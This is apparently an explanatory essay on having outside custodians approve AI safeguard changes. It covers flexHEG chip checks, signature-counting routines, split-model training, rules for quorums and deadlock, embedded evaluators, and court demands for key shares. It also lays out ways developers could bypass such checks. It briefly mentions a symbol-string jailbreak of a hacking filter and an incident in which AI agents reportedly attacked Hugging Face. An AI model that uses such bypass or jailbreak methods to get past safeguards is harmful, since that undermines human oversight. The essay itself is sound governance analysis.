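AI accelerators are the specialised chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs, that do most of the computation for large models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a check to these chips, through mechanisms abbreviated as flexHEG. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work.

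Each accelerator would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller chip called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the accelerator would pass through the guarantee processor, which could encrypt, record or block them. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the accelerator. The design would be open source so that parties who distrusted one another could all inspect it.

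In one proposed use, the guarantee processor would encrypt a model's weights before they left the device, so that only other approved devices could decrypt them. Those devices would run the model only with particular safeguards in place.

Petrie and colleagues leave open who decides which rules the guarantee processor enforces, suggesting options from the chip's owner to a group of states. If the developer owns the chip and sets the rules alone, the hardware adds no requirement for outside consent.

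### Counting the signatures

For rules that need several parties' consent, Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, published a short routine in pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. It decides whether to accept an update to the guarantee processor's firmware, the low-level software that would contain the rules. Its inputs are the update, the signatures submitted with it, the authorised signers' public keys and the number k. It works as follows:

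1. Compute the SHA-256 hash of the update.
2. Take each signature in turn. Skip it if the signer is not authorised, or if the routine has already counted a valid signature from that signer.
3. Verify the signature with the signer's public key. If it is valid, add the signer to the count.
4. Accept the update as soon as the count reaches k. If the signatures run out first, reject it.

Suppose an update needs signatures from 7 of 9 custodians, and one arrives with eight genuine signatures. Six are from custodians 1 to 6, one is a second signature from custodian 3, and one is from a former custodian. The routine counts six authorised signers and rejects the update. If it counted signatures without checking for repeats, custodian 3 could approve an update alone by signing it seven times.

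The routine would work equally well with a list of safeguards in place of the firmware. It relies on a separate key for each signer, and Petrie and Aarne recommend post-quantum signatures. But the routine cannot detect when two authorised names belong to the same person or company.

The routine also cannot determine whether an update is current. If seven custodians approved a weak version last year and a stronger one this year, the signatures on the weak version are still valid. Some devices prevent a return to old versions by storing a version number in secure memory and rejecting anything lower. A signature check on safeguards would need the same protection.

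Petrie and Aarne suggest that different updates could need different numbers of signatures. A change to the whole system might need approval from a large majority, while adjusting a setting within a fixed range might need only a smaller one. The filter limit in the earlier example could be such a setting, so custodians would not have to fully review every small adjustment. An update could also change the list of signers or the value of k, so custodians who approve such an update may be removing their successors' power to refuse later changes.

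A developer might ignore an approved update that strengthens a safeguard. To prevent this, the accelerator could require a licence, renewed periodically, that specifies the oldest version it may run. If each licence lasted three months, the developer could delay an update by up to three months.

### What the accelerator cannot see and what remains unbuilt

An accelerator can check weights and the code that runs on it more easily than a system prompt, which reaches it as numbers mixed with the user's text. Filters may run on other machines, and access rules usually sit in an ordinary database. A check on the accelerator could cover the prompt, filters and access rules only indirectly, by requiring an approved serving program that verifies them. The custodians would then also need to trust the path between that program and the accelerator.

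Petrie and Aarne divide the remaining development into four projects:

| Project | Estimated work |
|---|---|
| An enclosure that reveals tampering | 2–10 person-years |
| A trustworthy guarantee processor | 2–4 to study existing chips, 10–40 to design a new one |
| Accurate records of what accelerators compute | About 24 |
| Automatic checks of those records against the rules | 4 for basic checks, 10 or more for sophisticated ones |

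The total ranges from about 40 to more than 90 person-years, not including the work of combining the parts. A major outside effort would cost an estimated $10 million to $100 million. A gate that only verified signatures on weights and code could skip much of the work on recording and judging computations, but it would still need the enclosure and the processor.

Time may be a bigger problem than money. Petrie and Aarne thought the parts could be deployed within two to four years if they were easy to add to existing machines. If manufacturers had to build them into new accelerators, those accelerators could take about four to eight years to replace older ones in advanced AI development. Changing the firmware of existing accelerators would be faster. But many devices accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer, so the manufacturer would have to cooperate, and it could later sign a version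 without the check.

Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment of flexHEG by 2027. A year after their report, Ansari still rated its verification functions as needing research and development, a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. A related proposal would require several parties to sign before a large training run could begin. Ansari rated it lower, as speculative, because it had no prototype and designers had not settled how to manage the keys, choose the signers or handle a signer who did not respond.

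The three places for the check compare as follows:

| Place | How the developer could get around it | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment software | Edit the software or use servers without the check | Possible with existing tools |
| Secure enclave | Keep an unencrypted copy or defeat the enclave | Small trials and proofs of concept |
| Accelerator | Use other accelerators or defeat the enclosure | Mostly unbuilt |

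A developer that wanted to accept outside consent could put the check in its deployment software now and move it into enclaves once they can run its largest models. Waiting for flexHEG would leave current models without the check for years.

### Ways to avoid needing a signature

Even a perfect check protects only the copies of a model that have to pass through it. A developer that keeps an unencrypted copy of the weights can run it elsewhere, with any prompt and filters it likes. A developer that trained the model in the ordinary way had such a copy, and nobody can prove that it deleted every one. Training inside enclaves from the beginning would avoid this, but the enclaves might have to span thousands of accelerators working together.

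A developer that controls the check can remove it, and a court might order the developer to do so. The developer can also train a new model that the custodians have never seen, with different safeguards or none. This is expensive, but the developer still has the staff, data and computers that produced the previous model, and developers regularly replace their models anyway.

Customers could discourage these bypasses by checking the AI services they use. In the DNS, resolvers do the checking, and ICANN does not run most of them. Similarly, a customer's software could request an attestation from an AI service and refuse to use the service unless the attestation matched a list signed by seven custodians. The developer could still run another version privately, but could not pass it off to these customers as the approved one. This check would not prevent a secret copy for a few insiders, the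 danger that most concerns Forethought, because such a copy would not need to be accepted by these customers.

### Splitting the model itself

A more radical approach is to ensure that no one ever has a complete copy of the model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for many participants to train and run a model together while each holds only some of its layers. A language model processes text through a series of layers, so each participant does part of the computation and passes the result to the next participant.

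The obvious attack is to collect the parts gradually. A participant could leave, rejoin under another name and receive a different group of layers each time. To prevent this, neighbouring participants regularly change their weights in ways that cancel out. A much simplified example has two participants, one who multiplies a number by 6 and another who multiplies the result by 5:

| Time | First multiplier | Second multiplier | Combined effect |
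|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| After a change by a factor of 2 | 12 | 2.5 | 30 |
| After a further change by a factor of 4 | 48 | 0.625 | 30 |

The combined effect is always 30. But someone who copied the first multiplier after one change and the second after two would get 12 × 0.625 = 7.5. The real method uses large random matrices (grids of numbers), which are much harder to guess than a single factor. The participants discard each matrix after using it.

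Long and colleagues tested the method on models with about half a billion and one billion weights, which are small by current standards. After 10,000 changes, the models performed almost the same. Making a change every 30 seconds added 3% to the time to produce an answer and 10% to memory use. An attacker who combined mismatched parts and tried to repair them by further training needed at least 60% of the data needed to train the model from scratch.

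The system is meant to let people who contribute computing power share the revenue from a model, since nobody can take the model and sell it separately. It could also address the problem of the unencrypted copy. If outside custodians held some of the model's layers from the start of training, the developer would never have a complete model that it could run without them.

On its own, however, it would do a poor job of blocking unsigned changes. A developer that held the other layers could retrain them to weaken the model's refusals, and it could change the system prompt or filters without touching the custodians' layers. The custodians would still need a signed list and a way to confirm that the rest of the system matched it. The security analysis also assumes that any attacker controls only a small part of the total computing power, which would not be true of a developer that ran most of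 the machines.

A custodian who signs safeguard changes needs an HSM and time to review proposals, whereas one who holds layers of a model has to run powerful computers day and night, because every answer passes through them. If all the machines holding one group of layers stopped, the whole service would stop. The custodians could therefore shut down a misused model immediately, but their technical failures could also interrupt the service for every user.

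## Rules for approvals, emergencies, deadlock and replacing custodians

Custodians have to judge whether a change makes an AI model safer, because a check that counts signatures and compares hashes cannot establish this. They need rules on which changes to review, how quickly to decide, and what to do when they disagree or lose their keys. Bad rules can cancel the protection the cryptography provides.

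### What custodians have to judge

Many updates strengthen one safeguard and weaken another. Suppose a developer retrains its model, and the custodians send the old and new versions 1,000 forbidden requests on each of two subjects:

| Subject | Requests the old version answers | Requests the new version answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 40 | 5 |
| Hacking | 20 | 40 |

The new version answers 45 forbidden requests instead of 60, but twice as many about hacking. Custodians who looked only at the total would approve it. Custodians could agree beforehand that a clear rise in answers to forbidden requests on any subject counts as a reduction in safeguards. They would have to define "clear" as a number, because a rise from 20 to 25 could easily be chance, while a rise from 20 to 40 probably isn't.

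The tests have to cover everything on the signed list, not only the weights. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, warned that a weaker model with better software around it could outperform a stronger one.

Tests may also come too late. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a model's final version could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Developers often use models internally long before releasing them, so custodians who approved only public releases would have no say over those internal versions.

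### Every change or only reductions

Requiring approval for every change is the easiest rule to enforce, because the check rejects anything new, but it also creates the most work. A developer that made three changes a week would send the custodians 156 a year. If each took half a day to review, every custodian would spend 78 working days a year on reviews, and those with other jobs might start signing without reading.

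Requiring approval only for defined reductions in safeguards would save most of that time, but someone has to decide which changes are reductions. If the developer decides, it can avoid approval by describing a reduction as a repair.

A compromise is to require signatures for every change, but fewer for tightening a safeguard than for loosening one. Two custodians might be enough to approve a stricter filter, while a looser one would need five. Those two would in effect be vouching that the change is not a reduction, so a developer that could deceive or bribe them could pass off a looser filter as a stricter one. To limit the damage, the rules can make such approvals expire unless more custodians confirm them. They can also exclude changes to the weights from the lower threshold, because nobody can check weights by reading them. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that different kinds of update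 could need approval from different parties.

The number of signatures needed to loosen a safeguard determines how cautious a custodian the developer has to persuade. If nine custodians are ranked from most to least willing to loosen safeguards, a 5 of 9 rule means the developer has to persuade the fifth, while a 9 of 9 rule means it has to persuade the most cautious. Requiring all nine to approve a new restriction has the opposite effect, because the custodian most willing to take risks can then block it.

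### Approvals that expire

*Part III* of the flexHEG series (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses that reversed case and works out rules for an international agreement that AI chips would enforce. The custodians, called approvers, would be major states or groups of states, and in the basic design all of them would have to sign each new set of rules. Each approval would last for a limited time, such as three months, tracked by a clock in the device. Approvals of the first versions might last only a month, so that approvers could quickly correct faults. If an approval ran out before the owner installed a newer version, the device would lock down.

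Expiry forces owners to install new rules. Aarne and Petrie considered asking owners only to prove which version they were running, but an owner could install the new rules, prove it, and then switch back. Even if the devices prevented that, a state could delay its own update until its rivals had installed theirs, and for a while it alone could break the new rules.

Expiry also makes a refusal much more powerful. If approval needs 5 of 9 signatures and is permanent, five custodians who refuse to sign can only keep the current version in place. If approvals expire after three months, the same five can shut the system down within three months by not signing a renewal.

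Those five are the smallest blocking set, which has n − k + 1 members. Aarne and Petrie say that blocking a new rule takes n − k votes, which is one too few, because four refusals out of nine would still leave the five votes needed to approve.

In Aarne and Petrie's agreement, a state that had found a way around the controls on its own chips could disable everyone else's chips by refusing to sign anything. They therefore suggest letting fewer approvers, perhaps a majority or even just one, extend the life of the current version.

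Easy extensions could let a minority of custodians keep an old version in use. Suppose five of nine custodians approve a stricter version of a model after someone discovers a new danger. If an extension needs only three signatures, three of the other four could secretly extend the old version, and the developer could keep using it on some machines. Nothing on those machines would reveal that a stricter version existed.

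Requiring five signatures for an extension makes this harder. With nine custodians and five signatures needed for each approval, at least one custodian would have to sign both the new version and the extension of the old one. If custodians use separate keys, anyone who later compared the signatures could identify who signed both. However, only five custodians would need to refuse an extension to shut the system down, compared with seven when three signatures are enough.

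Aarne and Petrie also propose technical remedies. Chips could prove remotely which version they were running, although an owner might evade this check by claiming that some chips were lost in transit and moving them to a secret data centre. Alternatively, each approver's key could be kept in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting approvals. They leave the details to further research.

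They also consider accepting the power to shut systems down, on the grounds that AI development could affect all of humanity and should need the consent of every major party. The power might cover only chips used for AI research, so that existing services could continue.

### Fallbacks, ratchets and limits on future rules

A lock-down does less harm if devices can still run under a fallback set of rules. Aarne and Petrie describe a baseline ruleset, stricter than the normal rules, that a device would adopt when its approval expired. It would always allow small computations, so the approvers could not use the system to censor small models everywhere. Aarne and Petrie compare the ruleset to a bill of rights, but expect it to be very hard to build into early devices.

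An expired approval is easier to handle when an AI service runs on the developer's own servers. The check can store a second signed list, for a version with stricter filters, and load it when approval for the main version runs out. Customers would keep a limited service, so custodians would have less leverage if they threatened to refuse an extension. The custodians would need to retest this fallback version regularly, because attackers may find ways around its filters too.

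A ratchet permits change in only one direction. In Aarne and Petrie's version, rules can only become more permissive, which protects chip owners from abusive new restrictions. The easiest way to do this is to make updates optional, but then nobody can force an owner to fix a security flaw. Aarne and Petrie imagine using a ratchet after a major incident, when governments might ban most large computations and then allow them again one type at a time.

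For AI safeguards, the ratchet would normally run the other way, so that the developer could tighten them freely but never loosen them. This is simple to enforce for a number, such as the score at which a filter blocks a question. The check could let the developer lower the limit from 0.5 to 0.4 without any signatures. But it has no similar way to rank two sets of weights, and a developer could leave the limit alone and retrain the filter to give dangerous questions lower scores, so changes to the filter model would still need approval. A strict ratchet would also make mistakes permanent. If a filter wrongly blocked questions about drug doses, it would have to keep blocking them. It is more practical to require more signatures to loosen a safeguard than to tighten it.

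Custodians could also build limits on future rules into the check. Aarne and Petrie found it difficult to define an idea such as fairness between states precisely enough for this. Numerical limits are easier to write but can have gaps. For example, a rule that k may never fall below 5 would still let the custodians appoint six allies as new custodians. A 5 of 9 arrangement would then become 5 of 15, and the number of custodians needed to block an approval would rise from 5 to 11.

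### A 5 of 9 arrangement under strain

Suppose nine custodians each have a separate key, and approvals last 90 days. They use these rules:

| Decision | Signatures needed | Smallest blocking set |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency change to the system prompt, filters or access rules, valid for 14 days | 2 | 8 |
| Any other safeguard change, or confirmation of an emergency change | 5 | 5 |
| Extension of the current version for another 90 days | 5 | 5 |
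| Replacing a custodian or changing these rules | 6 | 4 |

If an approval expires, the service switches to a stricter fallback version. The developer can also switch to the fallback, or turn the service off, without asking anyone.

**An urgent security fix.** Users discover that adding a string of symbols to a request gets it past the filter against hacking. The developer writes a new filter rule. Two custodians on call that week read, test and sign it, and it goes into service the same day. The other seven have 14 days to examine it, and the fix becomes an ordinary approved version if five of the nine confirm it. Otherwise, the service switches to the fallback, because returning to the old filter would bring back the flaw.

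If the two on-call custodians were careless or corrupt, they could expose the public to a weakened filter for up to two weeks. A shorter limit would reduce that risk but leave less time to find five custodians and test the change. Some urgent changes, such as repairing a filter that blocks emergency medical advice, loosen a safeguard. These still need five signatures, so the custodians should be spread across enough time zones that five can be reached at any hour.

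Two custodians then lose their keys in separate accidents. Any five of the remaining seven can still approve a change. But a lost key has the same effect as a permanent refusal, so blocking a change now takes three custodians instead of five, and blocking the appointment of a replacement takes two instead of four.

Six of the seven should therefore approve two new custodians as soon as possible. The same update should remove the lost keys from the check so that nobody who finds one can use it. If two more keys were lost before then, the remaining five custodians could still approve ordinary changes but would be too few to replace anyone. If they lost another key, they could not approve ordinary changes either.

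Before the replacements arrive, the developer asks to relax the hacking filter for a group of security companies, which need the model's help to find flaws in their customers' systems. Four custodians agree and three refuse. The change needs five signatures, so the existing filter stays. The developer could try again with fewer companies or closer monitoring of their requests.

But the current approval expires in 20 days. Because two keys are lost, the three custodians who refused the change could also block an extension and force the service into its fallback version. They might offer to sign in return for a stricter filter on an unrelated subject. To discourage this, the custodians' agreement could let them refuse an extension only if they had evidence that the current version was dangerous. The check cannot enforce that rule, because it receives only signatures, not the reasons for withholding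 them.

The arrangement also needs a deadline for decisions. A custodian's silence after the deadline should count as refusal, because otherwise a developer could benefit from blocking a reply. Escrow agents usually do the opposite and treat a supplier's silence as consent. An arbitrator who could overrule refusals would break every deadlock, but the developer would then need to win over only the arbitrator.

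### Who may change the quorum

Suppose that loosening a safeguard needed signatures from seven of nine custodians, but changing the rules needed only five. Five custodians could reduce the requirement to five and then loosen the safeguard themselves. If five could also appoint and remove custodians, they could replace the other four with people who agreed with them. A safeguard is therefore only as secure as the rules for changing the quorum and the membership.

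That is a reason to require many signatures for such changes, but if the number is too high, lost keys could block them. Under a 9 of 9 rule, a single lost key would make it impossible to replace its owner. Six is a reasonable number for the example, because it is higher than the five needed for a reduction and still allows for three lost keys. A month's public notice before any rule change took effect would give other custodians and outsiders time to challenge an attempted takeover.

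A developer that fills vacancies can take control gradually. If nine custodians serve three-year terms and three retire each year, a developer that picked every replacement would have chosen six of the nine by the end of the second year. Those six could approve any reduction in safeguards and rewrite the rules.

### The custodian's agreement

The custodians and the developer need a written agreement, and its terms affect whether a custodian can afford to refuse.

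**Appointment.** A panel that does not answer to the developer should choose the custodians. The developer could object to a candidate on limited grounds, much as OpenAI can screen visiting evaluators for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Custodians should not own shares in the company, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires of outside evaluators. A single fixed term would remove the temptation to please whoever decides on reappointment. Custodians also need rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, like those in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, because the promise of a future job could influence them as much as a bribe.

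Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is taking no payment from OpenAI for its six-week assessment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. But custodians who must be on call for years would probably need a salary. The developer could put several years' salary into a trust in advance, and the trust would pay custodians the same amount whether they approved or refused a request.

The agreement should list the grounds for dismissing a custodian, such as bribery, losing a key through negligence or repeatedly missing deadlines, and state that refusing to sign is not one of them. The other custodians, not the developer, should decide. ICANN, by contrast, can itself dismiss a DNS volunteer who stays away for a year.

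**Liability.** Someone harmed by a model might sue the custodians who approved it, and the developer might sue those who delayed a profitable release. If custodians were liable for only one kind of decision, approving or refusing, they would have a reason to always choose the other. The agreement should protect them from liability for honest decisions of both kinds, but not for corruption or failure to look after a key. It can limit claims only by those who sign it, so members of the public could still sue.

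**Indemnity.** An indemnity is a promise to cover someone's legal costs and any damages they have to pay. An indemnity from the developer would be of little use in a dispute with the developer, which could stop paying. Insurance or a fund that the developer could not withdraw from would be safer.

**Notice of legal demands.** The agreement should require a custodian who receives a subpoena or court order to tell the other custodians promptly, unless the law forbids it. They could then get legal advice and work out how many signatures were still available. The agreement should also specify who responds when a demand concerns confidential material the developer has shared.

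That question arose in the United Kingdom on 4 December 2026. A House of Commons committee had asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of a report on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had written the report using Anthropic's internal data. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. The committee's request was not a court order, but custodians who relied on secret test results could face similar demands. Outsiders would also find it hard to judge whether the custodians had been right to sign unless the custodians could publish their reasons.

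### Outside evaluators as candidates

The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have let into their offices are obvious candidates for custodians. They understand the models, have already signed confidentiality terms and have some experience of disagreeing with a developer. But so far they only observe, and none of their published terms gives them a veto.

Anthropic has given six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to tools similar to those of its own risk assessment staff. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes the company as saying it cannot veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic decides whether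 information falls into these categories. The company also planned to propose, by 15 December, ways for governments to support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

OpenAI's terms are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Transluce cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, although it will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four evaluators could see the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators could ask to speak to more staff and that it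 expected to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo Research has better protection against a developer that wants to hide bad news. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms, which let OpenAI ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. It can also disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Custodians would need at least the same right to explain a refusal.

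Evaluators' timetables are too long for routine approvals. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months. A custodian may have only days to decide on a change, so it would need either continuous access or work that evaluators had already done.

Money could also compromise their independence. METR accepts no funding from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models. A developer could threaten to withdraw that access if METR refused a change. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying another of its evaluators, Goodfire, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. A custodian that a developer might buy would have a strong financial reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

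Evaluators would also have to protect their keys. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models and ran up substantial charges, and in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Even if a signing key were safe in an HSM, an intruder could alter test results so that a custodian approved the wrong version.

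An evaluator that approved a change would later have to assess the effects of its own decision, and might be slow to admit a mistake. It would be better for most evaluators to supply evidence and for other people to hold most of the keys. In the 5 of 9 example, evaluators might hold two keys, enough to approve an emergency fix but not a reduction, which needs five.

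## Court orders to hand over a key or a share

A custody agreement binds only the people who sign it, and a court can order a custodian to hand over a share even if the custodian has promised not to. Splitting a key increases the number of people an order must cover, but in the United States and the United Kingdom it does not in itself give anyone a right to refuse.

Compelled disclosure is most dangerous for decryption keys, such as the key to an encrypted backup of a model's weights, because someone who wants to force a safeguard change can seek an order requiring custodians to sign the change rather than hand over their signing keys. But anyone who obtains enough of those signing keys can approve changes without the custodians.

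### From subpoena to contempt in a US federal court

Most subpoenas do not need a judge's approval in advance. In a civil case, the court's clerk or a lawyer authorised to practise there can issue one, according to The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Rule 45 Subpoenas to Non-Parties, Second Edition* (2021), a guide from a legal research institute. In a criminal case, the clerk signs and seals a blank form, and the party that wants the evidence fills it in, under the federal rule in Justia's *Rule 17. Subpoena*. Prosecutors also use subpoenas to collect evidence for a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring charges.

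A civil demand for a share would usually go through these stages:

1. The party seeking the share sends a copy of the subpoena to every other party in the case, then serves it on the custodian, who may be anywhere in the country. A developer that was a party would therefore learn of the demand first.
2. The custodian can object in writing, normally within 14 days, which leaves the other side to ask a court to enforce the subpoena. The custodian can also ask the court to quash (cancel) or narrow it.
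3. The federal court for the district where the custodian must comply decides. It can transfer the dispute to the court hearing the main case if the custodian consents or the circumstances are exceptional.
4. If the custodian still refuses without an adequate excuse, the court can hold them in contempt.

Under *Fed. R. Crim. P. 17* (Justia), the court in a criminal case may quash a subpoena if compliance would be "unreasonable or oppressive". Criminal subpoenas may soon be available for more types of proceeding. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules* (Mosman, 2026) recommended allowing them for hearings on detention, sentencing and the exclusion of evidence, as well as for trials.

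A custodian could argue that the share is irrelevant to the case, or that disclosure would endanger people uninvolved in the case. A promise of confidentiality to the developer is a weaker ground for refusing, because a court can order the recipient to keep the share secret.

Federal law lets a court jail an uncooperative witness to make them comply, but for no longer than the proceeding or the grand jury's term, and never for more than 18 months. A custodian usually can't appeal until they have been held in contempt, so they have to risk the penalty to get a higher court's opinion.

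Subpoenas also interfere with refreshing shares. The Sedona Conference advises that a recipient must preserve the requested material until they have complied. A custodian who receives a subpoena for a share and then destroys it in a scheduled refresh could face sanctions, or prosecution if the aim was to obstruct the case.

### Who controls a share

A civil subpoena covers material in the recipient's "possession, custody, or control". Control can extend to material that someone else holds, and federal courts disagree about how far.

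Some courts ask whether a person has a legal right to obtain the material, while others ask whether the person has the practical ability to get it, even without a legal right. *Navigating 'Control' in a Matrix of ESI Discovery* lists the Second, Eighth and Eleventh Circuits among the federal appeal regions where courts use the practical test, and reports that the Seventh Circuit has rejected that test. Some courts that look for a legal right also require a party who lacks that right to name whoever holds the material.

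The Sedona Conference favours the legal-right test. In one of its examples, an outside company stores a manufacturer's payroll records, and the manufacturer has a contractual right to retrieve them. Employees suing the manufacturer should request the records from the manufacturer, not the storage company.

If the custody agreement lets an AI developer recall all nine shares at will, an opponent in a lawsuit would need only one order, against the developer, to obtain the whole key. The agreement should therefore give the developer no right to recall any share. Under the practical test, an opponent could still argue that a developer that can dismiss the custodians can also get their shares. Custodians who are employees are especially exposed to that argument. Rodriguez, a federal judge, describes similar disputes over whether an employer controls the data on its employees' own phones.

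### Why the privilege against self-incrimination offers little help

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to give testimony that incriminates them. Organisations do not have this privilege, and the person who keeps an organisation's records cannot use their own privilege to withhold those records. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Braswell v. United States* (1988).

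A grand jury had subpoenaed the records of two companies run by Randy Braswell. Braswell accepted that the contents were not protected, but argued that handing over the records would itself be testimony that they existed, were genuine and were in his possession. The court rejected the argument by five votes to four. It reasoned that a person who produces an organisation's records acts as its agent, so the act is the organisation's. Prosecutors therefore may not tell a jury that the person was the one who handed them over. The dissenting judges objected that the majority was using the employer's lack of privilege to force an individual to give incriminating testimony.

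A research group that held a share as an organisation could not claim the privilege against self-incrimination, however few people it employed. A Justice Department brief (2019) describes a district court that applied *Braswell* to limited liability companies too. The Supreme Court left open whether the rule also covers someone who can show that a jury would inevitably know who had produced the records, for example because that person is the company's only employee and officer.

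*Braswell* was about business records, but its reasoning would probably extend to a key share that someone holds on an organisation's behalf. It might also extend to shares held by nine individuals who had formed an association, since the same court applied the rule to an unincorporated trade union in 1944.

An individual who holds a share in a personal capacity can claim the privilege, but only if disclosure would help to incriminate them. For a custodian who is not a suspect, admitting to having the share is normally harmless, and the developer may already have published the custodians' names. If there is some risk, prosecutors can obtain immunity for the custodian, which prevents them from using the act of handing over the share, or anything they learn from it, against that person. The custodian then has to comply, so immunity doesn't make the key any safer.

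The privilege is more useful against questions. In *Curcio v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court held that a union official who had not produced the union's books could refuse to say where they were, because the answer might incriminate him. A custodian whose share had disappeared in suspicious circumstances might rely on that decision.

### Lavabit

The best-known American dispute over a demand for encryption keys involved Lavabit, an email service with more than 400,000 users. Its owner, Ladar Levison, resisted the demand for almost six weeks in 2013. *In Re: Under Seal* (Agee, 2014), a unanimous opinion of the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, sets out the history.

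The government was investigating one user, whose name the court kept secret. A badly redacted document released in 2016 showed that the account belonged to Edward Snowden, who had leaked NSA documents. On 28 June 2013, a magistrate judge authorised the FBI to attach a device to Lavabit's system that would record details such as the sender, recipient and time of the user's messages, but not their contents. The order also required Lavabit to provide technical help with installing and using the device. Levison told agents that Lavabit did not want to "defeat [its] own system". A second order on the same day required the company to supply the data unencrypted.

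Lavabit used only five key pairs to encrypt the connections between its servers and all its users, so anyone with the private keys could read any customer's traffic or impersonate the service. Levison, who had no lawyer, raised this objection at a hearing on 16 July but agreed to let the FBI install its device. Without the keys, however, the device couldn't pick out the data the FBI wanted.

Levison had already offered to collect the information himself for $2,000 and deliver it at the end of the 60-day order, or as time allowed, with daily updates for another $1,500. The government refused because it wanted the data immediately and could not have checked what he supplied. It also obtained a warrant for the keys. It had sought them through a grand jury subpoena too, but later withdrew the subpoena.

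On 1 August, the district court refused to quash the warrant and ordered Levison to hand over the keys by 5 p.m. the next day. Just before the deadline, Levison gave the FBI an 11-page printout in 4-point type, most of it illegible. On 5 August, the court imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day until Lavabit supplied the keys in a usable electronic form. Levison did so two days later and closed the service.

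Levison and Lavabit appealed against the contempt ruling and lost in April 2014 because they had not made their main legal arguments in the district court. On appeal, they argued that the law on recording devices did not authorise a demand for encryption keys. In the district court, Levison had said only that disclosure would compromise everyone's communications, and Lavabit had conceded at the August hearing that the government was entitled to the information. Agee held that it was too late to raise a new argument, even on a matter of public importance and even though Levison had sometimes lacked a lawyer.

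The appeal court therefore upheld the contempt ruling without deciding whether the government could compel a company to surrender its keys. The ACLU of Virginia, a civil liberties group, describes in *In Re* its argument that the district court had no such authority. EFF, a digital rights group, argued that the demand was unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures, but the appeal court answered neither argument.

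Custodians need a lawyer before a demand arrives, and the lawyer has to make every serious objection at the first hearing. Splitting Lavabit's keys among outsiders would have been difficult, because its servers needed them for every connection. Splitting a key is easier when people use it only a few times a month.

### The British power to require keys

In the UK, section 49 of the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* lets officials who lawfully hold encrypted information, or are likely to obtain it, serve a notice on anyone they reasonably believe has the key. They need permission, usually from a judge. The notice must be necessary for national security, for preventing or detecting crime, for the country's economic well-being, or for a public authority's legal functions. It must also be proportionate, and there must be no other reasonably practicable way to read the information.

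A recipient who has both the information and the means to decrypt it can normally provide a readable version and keep the key. A senior official can insist on the key only in special circumstances, after considering what else it protects and the possible damage to the recipient's business. A British company in Lavabit's position could therefore have raised the effect on its other customers from the beginning.

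A share probably counts as a key under the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000*, which defines a key to include data that opens information "with or without other keys". Someone who cannot decrypt the information alone must disclose whatever key they have. A person also possesses a key if they have an immediate right to obtain it from someone else, so a developer that could recall the shares would be at risk in Britain as well.

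Knowingly refusing to comply is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or indecent images of children. If prosecutors show that someone once had the key, the court presumes that they still have it. If the defendant produces enough evidence of having lost it, the prosecution must prove possession beyond reasonable doubt. Custodians should therefore report a lost share at once and keep a record of the report. The privilege against self-incrimination is a weak defence here too. In *R v S and A* (2008), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales compared an encryption key to the key of a locked drawer, which exists independently of its owner's will.

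A section 49 notice cannot require a key that its holder intends to use only for electronic signatures and has never used for anything else. This exception protects a custodian who uses a key only to sign approvals of changes to an AI safeguard, but the custodian would lose that protection by using the same key to decrypt a developer's confidential test results. Custodians therefore have a legal reason, as well as NIST's technical one, to keep separate keys for signing and encryption. The exception does not settle whether a court could order the custodian to sign.

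### Seven orders instead of one

Under a 7 of 9 rule, six shares reveal nothing about the key, so an investigator has to obtain seven or find somebody who can direct seven custodians. In the United States, obtaining seven could take seven subpoenas and lead to motions to quash in several courts, where one judge might accept an objection that others have rejected. If three custodians successfully resist, the key stays secret.

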